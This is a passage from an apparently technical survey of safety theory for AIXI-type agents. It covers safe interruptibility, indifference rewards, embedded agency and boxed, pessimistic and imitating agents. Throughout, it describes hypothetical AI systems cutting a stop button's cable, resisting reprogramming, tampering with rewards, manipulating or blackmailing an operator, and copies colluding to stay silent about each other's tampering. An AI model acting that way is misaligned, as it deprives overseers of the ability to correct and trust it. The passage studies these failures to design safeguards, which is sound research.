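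Orseau and Armstrong move the interruption from the environment into the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a ledge. The learning algorithm processes those actions as if the agent had chosen them. At step $t$, the button takes effect only with probability $\theta_t$, which must approach 1 over time. The probability starts below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it.

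A policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every policy to follow during interruptions, there is such a sequence $\theta_t$ for which the original policy is strongly asymptotically optimal along the histories of the interrupted agent. Optimality here compares the policy's value with the best attainable value, both calculated on the assumption that no further interruption will occur. A weaker version requires only weak asymptotic optimality.

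An agent that plans for interruptions fails this test. Suppose it can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to a second place. There it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always earning 1 is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the interruption button works at least half the time, visiting the second place is worth less than 1.8 for an agent that returns to its best actions afterwards. An agent that plans for interruptions therefore stays put forever and is never interrupted.

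Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms, handle this case differently. Both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state, and update an estimate using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next action. For the next action, Q-learning uses the best one, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the one the agent takes, even if it is forced. Suppose the tables already contain the correct values for an uninterrupted agent, and an interruption occurs at the second place. Q-learning still uses a value of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for going there. Sarsa uses 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is less than 1.8, so it learns to stay away after repeated interruptions.

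Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite Markov decision processes where every state stays reachable, provided that the agent explores enough. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to make the update after an interruption use an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also gives a result for all deterministic computable environments. AIXI is unsuitable here because it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal, so the paper adapts an agent by Lattimore and Hutter. This agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a list that fits its history, with occasional bursts of random exploration. It is safely interruptible in the weaker sense with $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. The button becomes reliable very slowly, and after a million steps it still fails to take effect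 about 7 per cent of the time. The agent also has to keep exploring, which is dangerous in a world with traps.

### Why this is not the same as accepting interruption

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) classifies interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their own mistakes. A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it gains nothing by either disabling the button or keeping it working. The warehouse robot may therefore cut the button's cable if the shortest route to the boxes runs over it.

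The guarantee also covers only interruptions that reach the agent through the designated mechanism. If someone cuts the robot's power or carries it indoors by hand, that event is part of the environment, and the robot learns from it as from any other. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an agent that learns about the button from a manual and includes it in its plans, because that agent resembles the one that stayed put to avoid interruption.

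An agent that never expects to be interrupted also doesn't prepare for it. For example, a kitchen robot might start heating oil a minute before its operators switch it off for the night. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. They suspect that these may need a completely different solution, because the agent should plan around the interruption without trying to prevent it.

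Everitt and Hutter's distinction explains much of this. Algorithms like Q-learning, which assume that later actions will be optimal, are usually self-corruption unaware. Such an agent accepts interruption because it doesn't take into account how its later behaviour will differ, which is also why the ignorant chess program is indifferent to a change of goal.

### Indifference and helper agents

Another approach changes the agent's rewards so that it can foresee an intervention without caring whether it happens. In an earlier proposal by Armstrong, the agent receives a compensatory reward when its operators intervene. Suppose it expects a total reward of 8 if it keeps its present goal and 5 if its operators press a button that gives it a new one. A compensatory reward of 3 makes both outcomes worth 8, so the agent has no reason to prevent the change or to bring it about. The compensatory reward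 has to equal the difference between the agent's two estimates. If it were 4, the agent would try to get someone to press the button.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three aims of such methods. The first is for the agent to pass smoothly from one goal to another, as in the example above. The second is for it to behave as if some event could never happen. The third is for its reward to depend on an event without the agent trying to influence that event.

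They illustrate the last aim with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 for asking to see an ID, and 1 if a random check of one per cent of guests finds that it made a mistake. Half the guests are adults, and two thirds of guests look like the age group they belong to. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young has an expected penalty of less than 0.01 and an expected gain of almost 1 from the drink, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

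One remedy replaces the event "this guest has a wristband" with "this guest would have one if the robot had checked every ID". The robot can't influence the second event because it depends only on the guest's age. Serving someone who looks too young now has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. A second remedy bases the reward for drinks only on guests whose ID a person has checked, which lets people control the robot through real decisions instead of hypothetical ones.

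A designer can make an agent behave as if an event will never happen by giving it the same fixed total reward whenever the event occurs. For example, an agent whose total reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet affects its reward only if the coin lands tails. An agent whose total reward is fixed if its stop button is pressed would plan as if the button will never be pressed, and could have the same accidents as a safely interruptible agent.

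Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that these methods work even for agents far more capable than their controllers and for rewards that people don't fully understand. Their proofs assume that the agent knows the true environment. If it doesn't, the designer must define the events and compensatory rewards within the agent's model. This is hard for an agent like AIXI, whose model is a mixture of programs that nobody has inspected.

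An agent that is indifferent about its own future isn't necessarily indifferent about the machines it builds. Everitt and Hutter raise this problem for self-corruption unaware agents. Suppose a cleaning robot with a faulty goal builds ten smaller robots to help it, and its operators then correct the first robot. The helpers keep the faulty goal. The first robot had no reason to prevent this, since it built them to get more done. It also had a reason to make them realistic agents, which protect their goals, because such helpers are more likely to achieve the goal they are given. The operators then have to find and correct ten robots that, unlike the first, will resist.

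## An agent that stands outside its own world model

AIXI can't predict changes to its own program, because none of its hypotheses contains that program. Each hypothesis describes an environment that takes in actions and returns percepts, and the calculation that picks the actions happens outside that environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Leike notes that dualism is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. A robot, however, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about, and its computer can break.

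AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses for a second reason: it considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is incomputable. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it therefore can't consider itself or other AIXI agents part of the environment. Some of the proposed repairs close only one of these gaps.

### The anvil problem

In a standard objection known as the anvil problem, an AIXI-controlled robot drops an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't understand that its thinking happens there.

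The objection is too strong as it stands. AIXI can learn that its percepts come from a particular camera on a particular robot, because a program that simulates a workshop and outputs the images from one camera is an ordinary computable environment. In that simulation, an anvil that crushes the robot also crushes the camera, and from then on the observations are blank and the reward is 0. An AIXI that gives this program enough weight will avoid anvils.

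AIXI can't represent damage to its own decision-making. Suppose the robot has two actions at each step, one that gives a reward of 0.9 and one that gives 0.1, and a knock to its processor would make it choose between them at random from then on. Its average reward would actually fall from 0.9 to 0.5. But AIXI is an ignorant agent in the sense of the previous section, so the robot expects 0.9 either way. It would accept the knock in exchange for any small reward.

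One reply is that experience of small damage could teach the robot to avoid large damage. If a bump bends a wheel, the robot covers less ground and earns less reward. A short hypothesis that explains the effects of light bumps will probably also predict some effects of heavy ones. The reply works for wheel damage because AIXI treats the wheel as part of the environment.

Extrapolating from experience is less reliable for fatal damage. Suppose the robot loses one step of reward from a bump of force 1, two steps from a bump of force 2, and so on up to force 5, the hardest it has experienced. The simplest rule predicts that it will lose 50 steps from an anvil hitting with force 50. If the robot would gain 60 steps' worth of reward by letting the anvil fall, it does so and loses all its future reward. Its experience couldn't have contradicted the rule, because it includes only damage that the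 robot survived.

For damage to the processor, the reply fails completely. Suppose a light knock makes the robot choose at random for 20 steps. About half of its actions then are bad, and each bad action earns 0.1, as the correct environment predicts for that action. Since only percepts change AIXI's weights, it learns nothing from the bad choices themselves. After a hundred knocks, the robot still expects to lose no reward from the next one. A designer could add a penalty for knocks, but would have to foresee every other event that might disturb the robot's choices.

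AIXI has no account of self-improvement because its world model does not include itself. It already has unlimited computing power, so a faster processor would not help it. An approximation that plans with the same formula would also assume that its later choices will be the best possible, so it would see no benefit in becoming a better planner. It might still build a powerful computer as a tool, since the computer would be part of the environment.

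### Copies and the grain of truth

The second gap matters when one AIXI interacts with another. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes two AIXIs that play a competitive game and observe each other's moves. Each AIXI is incomputable and is part of the other's environment, so that environment is also incomputable and lies outside the class of hypotheses. The guarantee that AIXI learns to predict its percepts therefore no longer applies.

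In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone, as long as each gives the others' actual policies a positive prior probability. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the policies of Bayesian agents that use the class as their hypotheses. Hutter considered it the most important fundamental problem in game theory and thought a satisfactory solution deserved a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

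An example by Leike shows why it is hard to find a class of policies that contains its own Bayesian agents. Two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. Suppose each agent believes the other will cooperate until some unknown step or until its opponent defects, whichever comes first, and will defect from then on. The best reply to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so this class does contain its own Bayesian agents. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

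Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a larger class changes the agents' beliefs and therefore their best policies, which may again be missing. Computable agents face a similar difficulty, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. Two AIXIs might still predict each other well. If both settled into cooperating forever, their moves would form a very simple sequence, but nothing guarantees that they will settle.

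### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this circularity in 2015 by giving every program in the hypothesis class access to a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that AIQI's guarantee also relies on.

A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$. If $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ is the actual probability when $T$ can use the oracle $O$, the oracle has to satisfy two conditions:

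$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O=1,\qquad \lambda_T(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O=0 .$$

In all other cases, such as when the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any deterministic answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither condition is violated.

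An agent can use the same device to choose between two actions. If the first has a value of 0.7 and the second 0.4, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. It is, so the agent takes the first action. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are optimal. Leike used this method to prove that a program with access to the oracle can compute the Bayes-optimal policy. The agent and its environments are therefore equally hard to compute, and the class of environments contains worlds with other agents of the same kind, which solves the grain of truth problem.

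Leike also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. An algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage $k$, it chooses approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, checks them by running the programs for $k$ steps, and backtracks if it can't extend the answers without a contradiction. Each stage has finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because the oracle is limit computable.

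Even agents that predict each other perfectly may not reach an equilibrium. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first earns 1 if the sides match, and the second earns 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The second earns 1/3 on average but could earn 2/3 by always showing tails. With dogmatic priors, both players believe that changing their policy would lead to a reward of 0 forever, so neither does. Leike proved that agents based on Thompson sampling, which explore more, approach an equilibrium in every computable multi-agent environment.

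Reflective oracles let researchers analyse a group of equally capable agents, such as a system and the AI guards that watch it, but they don't solve the anvil problem. Reflective AIXI can represent another robot whose choices become random after a knock, but it still plans as if its own choices will always be optimal. Wyeth and Hutter add that reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

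The oracle also changes what the agent believes about death. It assigns any probability missing from a hypothesis to actual percepts, so the agent can no longer represent its death as missing probability. Instead, a hypothesis has to predict the loss of reward explicitly.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct repair is to predict the agent's own actions as well. Hutter had suggested treating them as random variables drawn from a universal distribution, and Wyeth and Hutter worked out what happens. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$ for the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. It then predicts a percept by conditioning on the history and the latest action:

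$$\xi^{U}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

The agent's own actions now change the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, and the first gives the action "left" a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. After going left, the agent gives the first hypothesis a weight of 3/4, whereas AIXI would keep the weights equal until the next percept. Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what taking it would reveal about the world. AIXI is closer to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes.

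Joint AIXI can fail in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. In 2009, Hutter asked whether Solomonoff's predictor would learn to predict such copies if the rest of the sequence was incomputable. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that, for some incomputable sequences of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct copy does not converge to 1.

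Joint AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of rewards is the product of its probabilities at each step, so it falls to zero. But if the copying environment has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, AIXI's mixture always gives the correct sequence of rewards a probability of at least about one in a million, whatever actions the agent takes.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the agent rescales the probabilities of the semimeasure $\xi_U$ at each step so that they sum to one, it eventually predicts every percept correctly in any deterministic environment of the class, even if an adversary chooses the agent's actions. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments with random percepts, but the question is open.

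Together, the two results explain the failure. The rescaled probability of the correct copy approaches 1, so the probability of the wrong copy becomes negligible by comparison. The original predictor must therefore keep assigning a substantial probability to receiving no percept at all. If this missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, joint AIXI would repeatedly expect to die with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, while AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive.

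The negative result covers only actions chosen to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it is difficult to guarantee anything about those actions. But in the copying environment, the best action is always 1, and an agent that settled on it would produce a sequence of ones, which Solomonoff's predictor learns easily. It is therefore unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

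They also describe a variant that first extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis and then updates the weights using percepts alone. Its mixture gives every percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so the variant doesn't fail on the copying environment.

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so it can learn that its choices become erratic after a knock to the processor. This knowledge doesn't make it more careful, because it still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, including those after a knock.

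### Removing the boundary

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes further by placing the agent inside the computation that produces the universe. Wyeth and Hutter describe its most extreme model, in which the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that runs the universe. The machine can overwrite these bits like any others, so dropping an anvil on the agent, upgrading it and copying it are all just changes to the tape.

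Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Theorems about AIXI describe how an agent's predictions improve as it acts and receives percepts. If the universe can change any part of the agent at any time, nothing ensures that the same agent will continue to exist and learn.

### Many agents that model themselves

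*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps actions and percepts but adds a model of the agent. Its main purpose is to explain how several learning agents can predict one another. Each hypothesis is a universe $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for the agent's next action as well as for the next percept. The mixture of all universes, $\rho$, therefore has two parts. The self-model $\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ predicts what the agent will do, and the environment model $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ predicts what will happen next. As in joint AIXI, the agent learns from its own actions:

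$$w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})} .$$

The framework requires a grain of uncertainty, meaning that $\rho$ gives every finite history a positive probability. Otherwise the environment model would be undefined after actions that the agent was certain not to take. The main convergence theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that $\rho$ gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. The agent's predictions of its own actions and its percepts then converge to the truth.

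The true universe includes the agent, so it depends on the agent's beliefs. A different prior may lead to different actions and therefore a different universe. For AIXI, the true environment is the same whatever the agent believes.

The framework offers two ways to choose actions. The embedded best response is the best policy according to the environment model. It ignores the self-model, so it has the same blind spot as joint AIXI. The one-step planner compares only the next actions and uses the self-model to predict what the agent will do afterwards. In the earlier example, a light knock made the robot choose at random for 20 steps, losing an average of 0.4 reward per step. If the robot's sensors register knocks, the self-model can learn this pattern, and the one-step planner then includes the total loss of 8 when it compares actions. The robot can now learn from small damage to avoid damage,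 though it still has to extrapolate to damage that it wouldn't survive. Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own policy, could learn this too.

The one-step planner can also anticipate its own improvement. Each step improves on the behaviour the self-model predicts, and the self-model learns to predict these improvements. This partly accounts for self-improvement, since the agent's policy gets better with experience, but it doesn't cover how a faster processor or a better algorithm would affect an agent with limited computing power.

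### What changes between copies

Whether an agent predicts its own actions also affects how it treats copies of itself. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once with Leike's payoffs. If it believes that the other player cooperates with probability $c$ regardless of the agent's own action, cooperating is worth $0.75c$ and defecting is worth $0.75c+0.25$, so it always defects.

If the other player is a copy, the agent's choice is evidence about the copy's. Let $q$ be the probability that both make the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $0.75q$ and defecting has one of $1-0.75q$, so cooperation is better when $q$ exceeds 2/3. With an exact copy, $q$ is 1, and the agent expects 0.75 from cooperating and 0.25 from defecting.

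*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such resemblances functional similarities. They can arise when agents share an origin, such as the same base model, or have found similar solutions to a problem. A universal prior favours them automatically. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, the description of a universe with two copies needs to include the program only once, plus a few bits to run it twice, while two unrelated programs of that length may need 2,000 bits.

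The framework defines two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given the true similarities between the agents. If their priors contain a grain of truth, the agents come within any chosen margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they need further conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium.

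The framework supplies the grain of truth either by extending reflective oracles or by using a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. This predictor exists mathematically, so a hypothesis class can include both all computable universes and the agents that use the predictor.

Designers don't always want copies of an agent to cooperate. Suppose a designer runs two copies and rewards each for reporting the other's attempts at tampering. If both get more reward by staying silent than by both reporting, but each would get the most by reporting alone, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The copies will report each other if they ignore their similarity, but may stay silent if they recognize it. Making agents better at modeling their equals could therefore weaken a safeguard that relies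 on rivalry between similar systems.

### What the reward still refers to

According to *From AGI to ASI*, the 2025 framework has addressed both AIXI's inability to see itself as embedded and its inability to consider other AIXIs. The claim about other AIXIs is well supported. The claim about embeddedness is true of prediction, but only some of the framework's agents use their self-model when they plan, and none of them has to manage limited computing power.

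The framework also leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The value of a universe is still the expected discounted sum of the rewards in the agent's percepts. Reflective AIXI and joint AIXI also maximize rewards in their percepts, so none of these repairs removes the incentive to tamper with the reward or resolves the ambiguity of ordinary reward data.

A self-model may even make these problems worse, because an agent that plans with one resembles the realistic agents in the previous section. A robot with the foresight to protect its processor also has a reason to resist operators who plan to reprogram it if the change would lower its future reward.

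Removing the boundary completely would still leave the problem of specifying the goal. If the agent is just bits on a tape and nothing counts as its percepts, its goal has to refer to something else on the tape. The designer then has to say which patterns of bits amount to a clean floor, even though nobody knows the program that runs the universe.

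## Limiting how far the agent optimizes

A designer can leave the reward as it is and restrict how the agent pursues it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and co-authors have developed such restrictions for AIXI-type agents. Under each one, the agent forgoes some reward by design, because the highest rewards may be available only through tampering.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It works in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining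 step gets a reward of 0.

The operator must leave the room before doing anything outside that the agent has persuaded them to do. By then the agent has received all the rewards it optimizes for, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world.

In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around each inner layer and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less risky than coal mining.

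A human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions in some episodes. The probability of such an episode is proportional to what the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so these episodes become rare. In all other episodes, it maximizes expected reward under the single most probable environment. If its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, its reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

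### The memory penalty

The sealed room removes the incentive to seek power only if the agent understands how the room works. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the number. This is a version of the signal hypothesis, which the agent can't refute by working honestly.

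Cohen and colleagues therefore change the prior. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during one. Each extra cell allowed during an episode multiplies the hypothesis's prior weight by a constant below 1. An accurate model of the sealed room can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. If a model's current rewards depend on later events outside the room, it has to compute those events before it outputs the rewards, which should take more cells. If the constant is 1/2, forty extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a trillion.

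In the paper, an environment is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. By the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign environments approaches 1 as the designer makes the penalty more severe.

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate environment that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Evidence eventually eliminates the inaccurate environments, the penalty probably eliminates those that need more memory than the true one, and by assumption only benign ones remain. The accuracy requirement is important because a model that simulates the room less accurately could use the memory saved to model the outside world crudely.

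Nobody has proved this assumption. For preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard of learning agents for ten small control tasks. For each task, they found the narrowest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Its width was 8 for a pendulum with three state variables, and 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24 state variables each. But these networks choose actions instead of modelling an environment, and making a task harder isn't the same as adding the outside world to a room.

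The theorem also does not cover the period before the agent settles on benign environments. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough to make plans for the outside world. The mentor could teach it this deliberately.

Even an agent with no goals in the outside world has a reason to influence the operator, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a right one. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this by trial and error. A team that discovers a mistake can return better informed and ask the agent to criticize its next proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets full reward. The agent can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works only if the operator recognizes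 the threat. A medical treatment with a hidden flaw could do great harm once someone uses it, even if the agent made no threat.

BoMAI suits tasks that end in a text the operator can judge on the spot, such as a proof or a research plan, but it can't run a factory. An agent with a long horizon and an internet connection would be cheaper to house and could do more, so a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to build one without the room. BoMAI could only help counter such a competitor by advising people who might be able to act against it.

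### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent that acts directly in the world needs a different restriction, because no designer can list everything it should avoid. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* assumes the worst among the hypotheses it finds plausible. It ranks environments by their current weight and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. From this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$, it chooses the policy

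$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Suppose the agent considers four environments with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar plan is worth 0.7 in all of them. A new plan is worth 0.95 in three, but 0 in the one with weight 0.08. An agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the new plan, which is worth 0.874 on average. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent must include the third environment, where the new plan is worth 0, so it keeps to the familiar plan. With $\beta=0.85$, it considers only the first two environments and chooses the new plan.

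Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on a mentor to explore. At each step, it draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn there. The mentor chooses the action if this amount exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. If the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, the probability of deferring goes to zero and the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

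The main safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The proof uses the idea behind the dogmatic prior to show why the agent avoids causing an event $E$. The agent's class contains an environment $\mu_E$ that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Until $E$ happens, the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$ stays at a constant $c_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays in the plausible set, and any policy that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to define $E$ or even recognize it, but some program within the class's limits on time and memory must be able to determine from the history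 and the next action whether $E$ occurs.

The guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If $\mu$ starts with a weight of 0.1 and $\mu_E$ has a thousandth of that, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.999999. If the mentor chooses every action for a long initial period, the weight of $\mu$ can rise, which reduces the pessimism required.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first disaster of some kind will also avoid being the first to cure a disease, if the two events are about equally simple to describe.

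Even when the mentor takes the last step, the agent can help create a situation that the mentor alone would hardly ever have reached. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. For any $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who watches the choices eventually becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. With $\beta$ near 1, the theorem still implies that the agent probably won't make the choice that first convinces the observer, so the mentor probably does. The designer therefore also has to trust the mentor in situations that the agent helped create.

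Pessimism may also stop the agent from testing whether tampering increases its reward. In the earlier example, a one-step test had a higher expected total than honest work, but if the world hypothesis is true, the test lowers the total from 800 to 799.2. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses plausible judges the test by this worst case and keeps working. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* presents a version of this argument as informal and unsettled. The argument fails if an accident, such as a misread camera image, refutes the world hypothesis.

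How much such an agent would outperform its mentor is also uncertain. Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain, and hesitantly answer "very often". Fewer patterns are certain enough for an agent with $\beta=0.999999$. In the example with four environments, a competitor's agent would choose the new plan and come to no harm 92 per cent of the time. A cautious developer could therefore fall behind for a long time before anyone saw the benefit of caution.

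### Imitation that asks for help

A more restrictive option is to drop the reward and have the agent imitate a person. Earlier theory covered imitators whose environment restarts, such as a driving program that gets a new car after each crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider an imitator whose environment never restarts.

Their imitator holds many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It considers every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3. With the remaining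 probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. The imitator started by considering about half a million possible demonstrators. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

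They also proved that requests for help become rare and that events the demonstrator would almost never cause stay unlikely. Let $p$ be the probability that a bad event happens within $t$ steps if the demonstrator always acts, and let $w$ be the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. For very small $p$, the bound on the event's probability under the imitator is roughly

$$\frac{t^{2}s}{\big(\ln(1/p)\big)^{3}},\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

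where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. One has to add a probability of at most $\alpha/w$ that the imitator at some point stops taking the true model seriously.

The bound is 0 when $p$ is 0, but it is very weak for events that are merely rare. With two actions, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the event's probability under the demonstrator has to be below about $10^{-16{,}000}$ for the bound to fall under 1 per cent, even for a single step. The imitator in the travel agency did far better than such a bound suggests, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether they could improve the bound. The other weaknesses they name are that the imitator's class has to contain the true demonstrator model, which is often unrealistic for a human, and that choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of that model's prior weight.

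An imitator can save its demonstrator a lot of work, but it isn't designed to do that work better than the demonstrator does. Its owner would lose to any competitor whose agent clearly outperforms people.

### Staying close to a base policy

A designer who wants more than imitation can let the agent pursue reward while keeping it close to a base policy, such as an imitator. One method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent ranks the base policy's possible plans by expected reward and picks one at random from, say, the best 10 per cent, measured by the base policy's probabilities. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. This limit applies when the agent chooses a complete plan once. If it instead quantilizes at each of 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become up to $10^{20}$ times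 as likely.

The more common method sets a budget or a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\xi$. For complete sequences of actions $a$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)},$$

measured in nats. An agent that is certain to do something to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 uses up about 10 nats. Anything that is impossible under the base policy has an infinite cost.

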